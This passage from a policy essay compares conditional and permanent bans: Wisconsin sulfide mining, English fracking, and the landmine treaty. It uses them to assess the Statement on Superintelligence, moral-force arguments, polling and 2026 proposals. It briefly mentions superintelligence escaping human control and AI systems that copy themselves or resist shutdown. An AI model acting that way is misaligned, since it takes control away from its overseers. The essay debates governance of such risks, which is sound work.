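The first serious attempt came from the company behind a proposed zinc and copper mine near Crandon, in the north of the state. ZNetwork's *Crandon Mine Update, Wisconsin* reports that the company offered mines including Sacaton in Arizona and Cullaton in northern Canada as examples, and describes this as an attempt to get round the law. The department never had to give a final answer, because two Native American tribes bought the Crandon site in 2003 and withdrew the application.

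Supporters of mining later preferred a Wisconsin example, the Flambeau copper and gold mine. But LexBlog notes that Flambeau ran only from about 1993 to 1997, so it could not pass the ten-year operating test. It had been closed long enough that it might have passed the closure test, although monitoring after it closed showed elevated copper.

Whether that copper was pollution became a legal question, because the 1998 law counted only damage that a legal proceeding had found to break an environmental law. In 2012 a federal judge found eleven violations of the Clean Water Act at Flambeau, and the Sierra Club treated this as settling the matter. An appeals court reversed the ruling the next year because the company had relied on the state's assurance that its permit was enough. The reversal affected whether Flambeau could count as clean under the 1998 law. The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty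 (2021), a conservative legal group, defends the mine's record.

In December 2017 Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the law as a member of the assembly, signed its repeal. Infosuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated* reports that the department had never determined that any mines met the standard. The repeal's supporters said the state's ordinary environmental rules would provide enough protection. The repeal still stands in 2026, though no company has yet opened a sulfide mine under it.

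Nobody had passed the test in nineteen years, so the mining industry regarded it as effectively a ban. In a briefing against repeal, the Sierra Club wrote that Wisconsin should not give up a safeguard "simply because the mining industry can't or won't meet the law". Who is right depends on whether a clean sulfide mine is possible, and the lack of an approved example is consistent with either view. The same dispute would arise if a prohibition on superintelligence lasted twenty years.

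### Fracking in England

Fracking means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it and release gas. England halted fracking in 2011 after small earthquakes near Blackpool. Ministers lifted the halt in 2012, after studies, but required operators to stop whenever they set off a tremor above a very low limit. In August 2019, fracking at Preston New Road, close to the earlier site, caused an earthquake of magnitude 2.9.

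On 2 November 2019 the UK government announced a moratorium on fracking "until compelling new evidence is provided". Its *Government ends support for fracking* attributes the decision to the regulator's finding that nobody could accurately predict how likely or how strong the resulting earthquakes would be. The energy secretary would judge whether new evidence was compelling. The government introduced a "presumption against" giving consent rather than a new law, and the minister would still consider each application on its merits.

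The UK government halted fracking six weeks before a general election. PBS's *UK halts fracking ahead of election; some want permanent ban* (2019) quotes critics who called the halt a stunt. Drill or Drop (2019), a news site about onshore drilling, cited earlier polling suggesting that support for fracking could cost the Conservatives marginal seats. It also reported questions about what would count as the "compelling evidence" needed to lift the halt. The party's manifesto set an even stricter condition, requiring the science to show "categorically" that fracking was safe.

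Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas very expensive. On 22 September the business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, lifted the fracking moratorium. The same day the government published a British Geological Survey review of what scientists had learned since 2019. They had learned little that helped them forecast large earthquakes from fracking, which was still difficult and very uncertain.

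In the debate recorded in the House of Commons' *Shale Gas Extraction* (2022), Labour's Ed Miliband challenged Rees-Mogg over the government's decision to lift the fracking moratorium. Rees-Mogg told MPs that fracking was safe, but his written statement argued instead that the country should tolerate more risk and disturbance in the circumstances. Researchers at the London School of Economics could not find evidence that it was safe. LSE's *Statement in response to UK government decision to lift the moratorium* notes that in 2019 the regulator could not rule out earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more, which can damage buildings, and that the new review did not rule them out.

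The industry saw the same review as a reason to drill. Its trade body, UKOOG (2022), pointed out that the Geological Survey wanted more British data and said companies were ready to provide it. Dean Ball raises this circularity objection against a ban on superintelligence. It had some force in the case of fracking, because no company had fracked an English well since 2019, so there were no new fracking-induced earthquakes in England to study.

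Truss had also promised that fracking would happen only with local support, a local form of public buy-in. Her government had not worked out how to measure that support when Labour forced a vote on a ban on 19 October. The vote ended in chaos, and Truss resigned the next day. Rishi Sunak signalled a return to the manifesto on his second day as prime minister, as Drill or Drop's *Campaigners welcome U-turn on fracking moratorium* (2022) reported.

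The new business secretary restored the moratorium on 27 October, five weeks after Rees-Mogg had lifted it. In *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration*, Shapps (2022) cited the same Geological Survey review that had accompanied the lifting. In a letter to fellow MPs, Shapps (2022) acknowledged another reason, writing that colleagues had "made clear the views of your constituents" and that the new administration had listened. The moratorium was therefore restored after a change of prime minister, without any change in the evidence.

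The government is now moving to remove the condition. In June 2026 the energy minister Whitehead (2026), in *Fracking*, said that a coming law would stop new licences that companies could use for fracking, while the moratorium would still apply to existing ones. The government introduced the bill in November, aiming to "permanently block" fracking, according to *Energy Independence Bill* (Holder, 2026). The Commons held its main debate on the bill on 2 December. Campaigners had wanted a law because the Reform party favours drilling and because, as Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* argues, a moratorium that exists only as policy is easy to drop.

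Even a permanent ban would leave the definition of fracking in dispute. The moratorium covers only operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total. Companies want to crack rock with less than that at three English sites, and Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) quotes a minister's view that this does not carry the same safety risks. The Liberal Democrat MP Claire Young would rather define fracking by its purpose and effects than by "an arbitrary measure of fluid used". Drafters who limit AI by counting computing operations face the same choice, because officials can measure a quantity more easily than an intention.

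### A permanent ban under strain

If conditions are so easy to ignore or repeal, an unconditional ban might seem safer. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is the obvious comparison, since several groups behind the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had helped win it. Its member states promise "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, so evidence about better mines, such as ones that switch themselves off, would not reopen the question.

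Any member may leave the Mine Ban Treaty by giving six months' notice and explaining why. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice between June and August 2025, and all five had left by late February 2026. Each has a border with Russia, which never joined. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 votes to 18. The five governments argued that they might need mines against an invasion, not that mines had become less dangerous to civilians.

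Ukraine could not withdraw from the Ottawa mine ban treaty, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations instead, but other members dispute that the treaty allows this.

An exception for countries under threat would have kept all five in the treaty, but nearly every army that lays mines believes it is under threat, so the exception would have covered almost all of them. Because the ban was permanent, each government had to leave publicly, whereas Rees-Mogg could restart fracking while the formal test for lifting the moratorium was still about evidence. About 160 countries are still in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

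### Evidence, votes and changes of government

| Halt | Was there a finding that the condition was met? | What changed the halt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | No, and the text does not require one | Norway's objection and Japan's departure | In force |
| Reactors in California | No | Nothing so far | In force |
| Sulfide mining in Wisconsin | No | A vote of the legislature in 2017 | Repealed |
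| Fracking in England | A minister called it safe, without new evidence | Two changes of prime minister in 2022 | In force, with a permanent ban before Parliament |
| Anti-personnel mines (permanent ban) | No condition | Five governments' fear of Russia | In force for about 160 countries |

The earlier fracking halt came closest to being ended by evidence. In 2012 ministers let the industry resume on the basis of studies and a new safety rule. Seven years later there were stronger tremors than before. The studies had some value, since the rule did make the company stop, but the condition for resuming, though formally met, turned out to have been met too soon.

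How long a halt lasted depended mostly on who could end it. A single minister could lift England's fracking moratorium, and one did within three years. Repealing Wisconsin's mining moratorium took a majority in each house and the governor's signature, and the law lasted nineteen years. The whaling moratorium can be ended only by three-quarters of the governments voting, and it has been in force since the 1980s. California is a partial exception, because its legislature could repeal the ban on new reactors by an ordinary law but has not done so in fifty years.

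Four cases are too few to establish how often conditions fail, especially when people remember these four for the long quarrels they caused and more easily forget halts that ended quietly. In 1974 geneticists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They lifted most of the suspension the following year, after a conference at Asilomar in California had settled on containment rules. Including this case would make conditions look much more workable. Heritable gene editing would add a different outcome, since the demand for public consensus faded while the practice stayed off limits.

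The cases also do not show whether the halts were wise. A condition that nobody ever meets may be badly drafted, or it may be correctly keeping out something dangerous. Determining which was true in Wisconsin would require knowing how clean the unbuilt mines would have been.

Superintelligence would be a harder case than any of these four industries. They already existed, so anyone judging whether a condition had been met could examine real whale populations, reactors, mines and wells. Wisconsin could ask for an example mine because companies had mined sulfide ore for generations. Building a superintelligence to serve as an example would break the prohibition.

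Defection would also matter more under an AI halt than it does under the whaling moratorium. Norway's whalers kill hundreds of minke whales a year, but the moratorium still protects whales almost everywhere else. If a single country built an uncontrollable superintelligence, it would defeat the purpose of the halt for all the others.

The older halts were also fairly easy to keep. Few people still eat whale, California could burn gas and build solar farms, and Britain could import its fuel. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made restraint harder, Britain lifted its conditional halt on fracking within months, and five countries left the permanent ban on landmines within four years. Frontier AI companies already earn far more than English shale gas ever has, and governments see military uses for the technology. A halt on superintelligence would therefore face similar pressure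 from its first day, and a government that lifted it might not be able to reinstate it five weeks later, as Britain did with fracking.

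## Whether a condition weakens a demand's moral force

A government that wants to use landmines again has to publicly reject a moral judgement as well as leave a treaty. The Statement on Superintelligence says when its prohibition may end, and critics can argue that this condition weakens its moral force, meaning its power to make people see an act as wrong rather than unwise or premature.

### The argument, premise by premise

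The argument has five steps.

1. People condemn an act as wrong in itself only if it has a fault that good performance would not remove.
2. Campaigners who would lift a ban once a test is passed imply that the act would then be acceptable.
3. So they condemn only doing it too early, and not the act itself.
4. The dispute then moves to the test: what it should measure, and whether anyone has passed it.
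5. Developers know more about such tests than campaigners do, so they have the advantage in that dispute.

Torture shows why it is appealing to think that a condition weakens a moral demand. Nobody campaigns for a moratorium on torture that lasts only until interrogators can show that it produces reliable information. Anyone who did would have given up the principle that torture is wrong whether or not it works, and interrogators would soon offer data to meet the condition. Something like this happened with killer robots. Critics said that robots could not tell civilians from soldiers, and Ronald Arkin proposed to build robots that could.

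But the argument proves less than it seems to, because people also condemn acts that are wrong only because of the risk. They condemn drunk drivers, including those who get home without hitting anyone, but they don't condemn driving itself. A driver who has sobered up may take the same car down the same road, and the police have a test with a numerical limit for when that is allowed. In the same way, people who make a conditional demand can condemn companies that race towards superintelligence now. They can't condemn superintelligence as such, but a campaign against those companies may not need to.

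The second step is also weaker in logic than in practice. The Statement's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a signatory could accept them and still oppose superintelligence after both were met. Listeners, however, tend to hear the conditions as a promise to stop opposing it at that point.

The last step applies only to the safety condition, because developers know the most about whether their systems are safe but have no special knowledge of whether the public wants them.

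### Dignity before accuracy

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer made a version of this argument to the campaign against killer robots. Campaigners had won the bans on landmines and cluster munitions by showing that these weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the robot campaign led with the same objection. Rosert and Sauer agreed that it applied to current technology. They thought engineers were unlikely to solve the problem, but if engineers did, the objection would no longer hold.

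Rosert and Sauer saw two problems with basing the case for a ban mainly on civilian deaths. The first is moral, because a campaigner who does so seems to accept that machines may kill soldiers. The second is strategic, because opponents of a ban were already pointing to a possible "technological fix", which drew campaigners into hypothetical arguments about future sensors. Governments might also settle for restrictions, allowing the weapons at sea or inside marked zones where they expected no civilians. Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to lead with human dignity instead, and to say that only people may decide to kill. They noted that diplomats at a UN meeting in 2018 had agreed on ten guiding principles for these weapons, none of which mentioned dignity.

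They also answered three objections.

- Some critics say that dignity is too vague. Rosert and Sauer replied that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague too, and the laws of war depend on both.
- Others say that a dead person is dead, whoever or whatever did the killing. The reply was that it matters to the victim, and even more to the society that kills. If no soldier has to bear the burden of killing, that society may lose touch with humanitarian norms.
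- A third objection is that diplomats in the CCW deal with the laws of war, where dignity counts for little. Rosert and Sauer expected the talks to move elsewhere, perhaps to the UN General Assembly, where it counts for more.

The moral point is sound. Someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to kill a soldier should say so, because an argument about civilians doesn't express that objection. The strategic point is less secure. Rosert and Sauer expected dignity to win support because the public reacts viscerally to these weapons, but in the drone experiment three years later, most people chose the autonomous drone once they heard that it would hit fewer civilians. An argument from dignity can still hold if sensors improve, but it may not persuade a public that cares more about accuracy.

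In 2021 the two political scientists compared the robot campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines. The earlier campaigners could say simply that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians, and they could describe or photograph the injuries. But autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. The laser ban offers the robot campaign some encouragement, because states adopted it to protect soldiers, which suggests that harm to combatants can move governments as well as harm to civilians.

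The comparison led them to again recommend arguing from dignity, but to advise against calling for a "ban". They preferred a treaty that obliges armies to keep weapons under human control. This paired an absolute reason with a fairly flexible legal demand, and Stop Killer Robots has since moved in much the same direction. If the pairing works, a campaign's moral force depends more on its reason than on the form of law it seeks.

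Disarmament campaigners still speak in moral terms. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes Hine-Wai Loose of the group Control Arms, who calls it "a moral obligation" to show people in the worst situations that somebody is trying to help. Campaigners against superintelligence cannot make quite the same appeal, because superintelligence does not exist yet and so has not hurt anyone.

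### "Some" and "none"

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how enemies limit their wars, gave a different reason for preferring flat prohibitions. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), part of which appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he argued that the European armies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other because each side feared retaliation, not because they had signed a treaty against it.

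Enemies who can hardly talk to each other need a limit that both will recognise. Schelling wrote that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". The armies could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, but they would have had to agree on one of these rules without negotiating and then trust each other's reading of it.

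The same idea recurs in Schelling's earlier work on bargaining. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* illustrates it with two people dividing a pie. Someone who demands 52.3 per cent, unlike someone who asks for half, has to explain the number. Schelling noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something "crudely simple", such as equal shares.

This is an argument against partial permission rather than for a permanent ban. While the Statement's prohibition lasted, it would allow no development of superintelligence, which is as simple as "no gas". PauseAI would permit "some" training runs, under licence, and Stop Killer Robots would permit "some" autonomous weapons, under human control.

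"No gas" was also conditional, since either side would have used gas if the other had used it first. The limit stayed clear because both armies could expect to recognise a gas attack. "Broad scientific consensus" is much harder to recognise. Schelling's point is therefore a stronger objection to this particular condition than to having a condition at all, and a vote by a named panel would be clearer. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also be unclear, because superintelligence, unlike gas, has no agreed definition.

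### An absolute principle behind a conditional demand

A conditional demand can rest on an unconditional principle. One such principle is that nobody may expose everyone to a grave risk of death without their consent. It always applies, even to companies with good intentions. The same principle forbids developing superintelligence while the danger is grave and permits it once the danger has gone.

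However, this principle supports only part of the Statement. Suppose that in 2045 everyone agrees that a company can build a completely safe superintelligence, but 70 per cent of people do not want it. The principle would no longer apply, because there would be no grave risk, but the Statement would still keep the prohibition.

| Superintelligence is | Principle about risk | Statement | Permanent ban |
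|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and unwanted | Wrong | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Dangerous, but most people accept it | Wrong to those who refused | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Safe but unwanted | No objection | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Safe and wanted | No objection | Governments may allow it | Prohibited |

To defend the third row, the Statement's supporters need the argument from consent, which can have moral force even without danger. If a company secretly put a perfectly safe vaccine into the water supply, most people would be angry, even after seeing evidence that it was safe. The comparison works only if a superintelligence would be as hard to avoid as the water. If people could avoid it, it would be more like a safe product that most shoppers dislike, which few people think the law should ban.

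So the Statement would prohibit a safe system that people did not want, just as Stop Killer Robots would prohibit an accurate weapon that targets people. In this respect it is closer to a categorical prohibition than its critics acknowledge. It differs in the last row, and some signatories would be unhappy with that difference. Max Tegmark, who spoke to many of the first signatories, described their reasons in Shapira's debate. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts. Faith leaders thought superintelligence harmful to human dignity, and asked why they should help atheists build a new god when they already believed in one. Proof of safety would satisfy Mullen's objection, but neither that proof nor public support would satisfy the faith leaders.

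For people who object only to risk, a conditional demand is also the honest one. A scientist who would welcome a safe superintelligence but signs a call for "never" has misstated a belief, and opponents could fairly say so. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a post by campaigners, shows that this worries some researchers. The campaigners had circulated a statement among people who work on AI safety, supporting a ban with no condition for lifting it. Some agreed that a ban would be good but declined to sign. Their objections included that they would not support a permanent ban and that the statement gave no clear way to end it.

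The campaigners replied that no ban is permanent in practice. They wanted one about as hard to overturn as the bans on human cloning or ozone-damaging chemicals. They argued that any ban can end when scientists reach a consensus and the public supports lifting it. Those are nearly the Statement's two conditions. If the campaigners are right, the conditions only describe how such a ban would end anyway, and including them conceded little. But a company that believed it had met both conditions could quote the Statement and accuse governments of breaking their word, which it could not do under a ban that named no conditions.

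### The exchange of October 2025

People argued about the clause on the social network X as soon as the Statement appeared, and thezvi collected much of what they wrote. Dean Ball called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He thought any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", partly because it would need a global authority.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who often writes about AI, defended it. He argued that people can first state a value they share, so everyone knows how many others care, and work out specific plans later. He questioned Ball's assumptions about how governments would enforce the prohibition, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Someone in the exchange, apparently Alexander, also drew a comparison with the abolition of slavery.

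Ball replied that he supposed the analogy made sense. He wrote that he would have remained silent if the Statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". But the phrase "until proven safe" concerned him because he did not understand how existing research could go on under such a rule.

This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed. He had imagined the drafters meant the clause as a "conciliatory/compromise/nuance clause" that would appeal to people like Ball. "I guess they were wrong," he wrote. The blogger thezvi also expected most people to read the clause as a concession, and doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

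Ball's practical reason does not fully explain his preference, since "never" would block at least as much research as "until proven safe". He probably would have taken "never" as a statement of values that nobody was about to enforce, and took "until proven safe" as the outline of a law. In the later debate with Tegmark, Ball said he might have been open to a call for laboratories to give guarantees, backed by tests of their models. So he could accept a moral protest and might have supported a safety standard, but he objected to a ban that would last until such a standard was met.

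His reaction supports one step of the argument from moral force, because he responded to the condition by immediately asking how the test would work. It is much weaker evidence that "never" would have been the stronger demand, because critics may also stay silent about a demand they consider harmless. The condition also didn't matter to every critic. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, as if it had no condition and covered all AI.

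The comparison with slavery is better evidence, because British abolitionists had the same dispute. In 1823 they founded a society for the "gradual abolition" of slavery. That year the House of Commons resolved to prepare enslaved people for freedom, and to free them when this was compatible with their own well-being, the safety of the colonies and the owners' property. It left much of the work to slaveholder-dominated colonial assemblies, which mostly resisted. In an 1824 pamphlet, the Quaker campaigner Elizabeth Heyrick argued for immediate abolition, and the society adopted that aim in 1830. Parliament passed an abolition law in 1833, though the law paid the owners £20 million and made most of the people it freed work for them as "apprentices" until 1838.

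Here a condition did weaken a demand, much as the argument predicts. It implied that slavery was tolerable for the time being, and it let the people with most to lose decide when to end it. But slavery was wrong however well an owner behaved, so the abolitionists could drop the condition without leaving out anything true. A campaigner who opposes superintelligence only because of its dangers would leave out something true by dropping the condition that it be proven safe. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cautions that demands far outside the mainstream brought about communism and fascism as well as abolition.

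Tegmark preferred a comparison with child labour. He argued that people were right to demand a ban on it before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. In their debate Tegmark went further, saying the Statement's vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". The drafters, he said, had wanted to offer "moral leadership" and leave the wording of a law to experts.

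This is a fair answer to the complaint about definitions. The main international treaty on child labour lets countries allow light work from the age of thirteen, and such details have hardly softened the public's disapproval. But the answer does not address the condition for lifting a ban, because reformers did not ask for a ban on child labour that would end once factories were proven safe for children.

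Kokotajlo has since tried a third approach: in July 2026, he and five colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A fixed date gives developers little to dispute, but it has hardly any moral force, since nobody thinks the date itself determines whether superintelligence is wrong.

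### Moral conviction and trust

Psychologists have studied two effects that might give absolute demands an advantage. People hold moral views more stubbornly than other views, and they tend to trust those who follow absolute rules.

In *No Compromise*, Ryan (2017) used three studies to compare how far people saw political issues as matters of right and wrong with their attitude to compromise. On economic issues as well as others, those with more moralised views opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains. Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard* reports that people with extreme positions were also less willing to compromise.

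In earlier surveys of students and online workers by the same researcher, seeing an issue as moral was associated with more anger and disgust towards opponents, by roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the length of the scale. People inclined to moralise issues were also more active in politics. But in a national sample of Americans, the most moralising respondents scored only about 6 or 7 points higher than the least moralising on a 100-point scale of activity, and one of the two results was not statistically significant.

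The same national survey suggests that moral conviction does not require an absolute rule. Respondents saw education in more moral terms than abortion or same-sex marriage, although much of the argument over schools is about what works. People could presumably feel as strongly about a reckless AI company without believing superintelligence is wrong in itself.

The closest evidence on technology comes from *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, which reports three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults. Participants read a moral, nonmoral or control message about crime surveillance or hiring algorithms. Both moral and nonmoral arguments against the technology persuaded people. The moral arguments also made their attitudes more moralised, which tends to make people less willing to compromise, while the nonmoral arguments made their attitudes less moralised. A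 campaign that wants supporters who will not settle for less should therefore use moral arguments. But a conditional demand can also have a moral argument behind it, such as "nobody may gamble with your life without asking you", and the experiments did not compare conditional demands with absolute ones.

Moral conviction could also hurt a conditional campaign. Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) count the rejection of science and technology among the harms of moral conviction in *The Problem with Morality*. If campaigners persuaded the public that building superintelligence was evil, many people might go on rejecting it after scientists had agreed that it was safe, which would make the campaigners' own second condition much harder to meet.

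The research on trust starts from dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, asked participants to judge people who had either accepted or refused such a killing. Participants rated those who refused as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them with more money in economic games. In the Edge conversation *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the likely reason: someone who weighs consequences might, in some circumstances, decide to break a rule at your expense.

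Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, ran a similar test with a trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. According to the corrected figures, players sent an average of 69.2 per cent of their money to one type of partner and 57.7 per cent to the other. The higher figure is presumably for partners who had refused to kill, since Capraro and colleagues concluded that people trusted them more, though they were not in fact more trustworthy. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, pointed out that earlier studies had used only a few dilemmas, and found that the preference did not hold for all dilemmas.

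These games differ greatly from a campaign, because players were choosing a partner who might cheat them, whereas a voter who hears a campaign's demand is mostly judging a policy. Still, Kahneman's explanation could apply to campaigners. Supporters may wonder whether a group that says "until it is safe" will one day declare AI safe, perhaps after taking a company's money. A group that says "never" could also change its mind, but it would have to contradict itself in public.

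Another finding from this research favours the conditional demand. David Pizarro, one of the psychologists who ran the 2016 study, told Newswise that people do not admire rule-followers for sticking to the letter of the rule, but like such rules because they tend to stress "respecting the wishes and desires of others". This gives campaigners who demand public buy-in an argument unavailable to those who would forbid a safe superintelligence even if nearly everyone wanted it.

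## Whether a condition makes a demand politically viable

Campaigners who add a condition usually hope to win over people whom a permanent ban would put off. Whether it works depends partly on what counts as success. A petition shows who will sign a demand, and a poll shows what people tell a pollster they would accept, but neither obliges a government to act.

### Who signs

The Statement has an unusually broad range of signatories. Hardin lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it.

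Soon after the launch, thezvi recorded 32,214 signatures. The Statement's page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported 134,015. Its 2023 letter had attracted a little over 30,000. But that letter also asked for a temporary halt, and far more people had heard of the dangers of AI by 2025, so the growth doesn't show whether conditions attract signatures.

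Better evidence is that some AI safety researchers refused to sign a ban with no condition for lifting it, while people such as Stephen Fry, who see no need for superintelligence, signed the conditional Statement anyway. The condition therefore seems to have gained some signatures and lost few.

The signatories may agree on little beyond the demand itself, because they signed for such different reasons. They can campaign together while nobody has a safe design, but if scientists ever announced one, Bengio and the faith leaders might well disagree about whether to build it.

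Other campaigns have since borrowed the conditions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, whose text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, would prohibit superintelligence until there is public buy-in and scientific consensus that it "can be done" safely. This safety condition is easier to meet than the Statement's "will be done", which also depends on how carefully the builders behave. But the declaration would unconditionally prohibit AI systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown.

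Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by online video makers with more than 300 million subscribers, asks only for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It omits both the prohibition and the conditions.

### What the public supports

No published experiment appears to have asked randomly chosen groups about the same AI proposal worded as a ban, a pause, or a halt until AI is safe, though pollsters have varied other aspects of their questions.

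In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One group read only the question, another also read the case for a pause, and a third read arguments on both sides. Support was 58, 61 and 60 per cent respectively. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, puts opposition at 19 to 23 per cent. The arguments made little difference, but every group was asked about a pause, so the results don't show how support would change if the demand were different.

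In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute kept the wording of a ban the same and changed the alternative. Fifty-seven per cent of voters preferred banning a local data centre to having one with no rules for its AI, but only 38 per cent preferred the ban to a data centre with safety rules and job protections. That 19-point drop is much larger than anything YouGov found. The survey's conditional ban on more powerful AI also lost most of its support when mandatory standards were offered as an alternative.

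*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI and support for banning it on separate scales of three questions each. The ban questions covered AI smarter than humans, very large data centres and sentient machines, while the slowing questions covered AI development in general. A difference between the two scores could therefore reflect which technologies people want restricted as much as how strict they want the restrictions to be.

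Individual polls show majority support for several kinds of demand. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67 per cent of Americans in 2025 favoured a pause until stronger regulations were in place. A March 2026 poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found 69 per cent support for a conditional prohibition of superintelligence. Both results are close to the 64 per cent in the Institute's own poll. But the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland also found a bipartisan majority for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, so most Americans can support a ban even when it includes no condition for lifting it.

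Campaigners have argued about wording for three years, and the missing experiment to test it would be fairly cheap. If about 60 per cent of people support a pause, a pollster would need roughly 1,500 people in each group, or 4,500 across three groups, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference.

### What governments have signed

No government has adopted the Statement's prohibition. The closest thing to a joint position is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland. Its 22 signatories include two Finns and the president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries, not the 22 that Anthony Aguirre counted. Neither the United States nor China is one of those countries.

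They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also suggest that UN members explore an international institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", a trigger condition that would lead only to a meeting.

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for something similar that week. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that they used the Security Council to call for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Governments signed a text that the companies could largely accept.

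The Future of Life Institute made both an unconditional and a conditional demand within four days. On 24 September, Aguirre asked for a halt to recursive self-improvement, with no condition for ending the halt. On 28 September, the Institute's policy director argued in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) that countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". Neither demand has become law anywhere.

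### Why the condition did not win over opponents

Sriram Krishnan called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. As thezvi points out, Krishnan has said that he does not expect even human-level AI soon, so by his own forecast a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years. He might answer that officials would have to regulate weaker models to be sure of catching the dangerous one, and that companies could not know in advance where the threshold was. But that would be an objection to the ban's scope, and no condition for lifting the ban could resolve it.

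Dean Ball's objection, which he set out in the debate hosted by Shapira, is about power. It runs roughly as follows.

1. If one country bans superintelligence, another can still build it.
2. A ban therefore works only if every capable country joins and somebody can check that they comply.
3. Whoever does the checking would need access to data centres everywhere and some way to punish governments that refuse.
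4. Somebody must also do the research that would show superintelligence to be safe, so the authorities would have to approve a laboratory that may do what is forbidden to everyone else.

That laboratory would hold the monopoly that Ball fears, backed by an organisation that nobody could restrain. The fourth step matters most, because a permanent ban would need inspectors but no approved laboratory. For someone who fears concentrated power, the condition for lifting the ban makes the proposal worse. This fits Ball's remark that he would have kept quiet about a plain "never".

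According to thezvi, a critic named Simeon replies that governments already ban dangerous technologies without centralising power. Inspectors who enforce the chemical weapons ban can visit factories, but they do not command an army or own chemical weapons. This answers the third step better than the fourth, since the inspectors have no forbidden weapon to perfect.

Tegmark thinks a world authority may be unnecessary because governments would restrain their own companies. He distinguishes a race for economic and military dominance, which can be won with controllable tools, from a "suicide race" to release something nobody controls. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build a machine that could overthrow it. As evidence, he says Elon Musk warned Chinese officials of this in 2023 and China issued its first AI rules within a month. But China had regulated recommendation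 algorithms the year before, and the 2023 rules dealt mostly with what chatbots may publish. Tegmark may be right about the party's interests, but the timing of the rules is weak evidence for his claim.

Ball also described a law under which the Supreme Court would vote on each frontier model, considering only whether it was likely to take over the world. He would not support this law but would expect it to do little damage. He was much more worried about a panel that included union representatives and could also consider jobs. So of the Statement's two conditions, requiring public buy-in probably loses more support among people like Ball than requiring scientific consensus does.

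### The milder proposals of 2026

Some insiders have signed a request for less than a prohibition. In July, "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request leaves open when, or whether, anyone would use them.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. None of the four was among the Statement's listed prominent signatories. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

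If a laboratory would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, a wait of two to three months would make each cycle between a third and a half longer. That is about the least demanding halt that would still slow anyone down.

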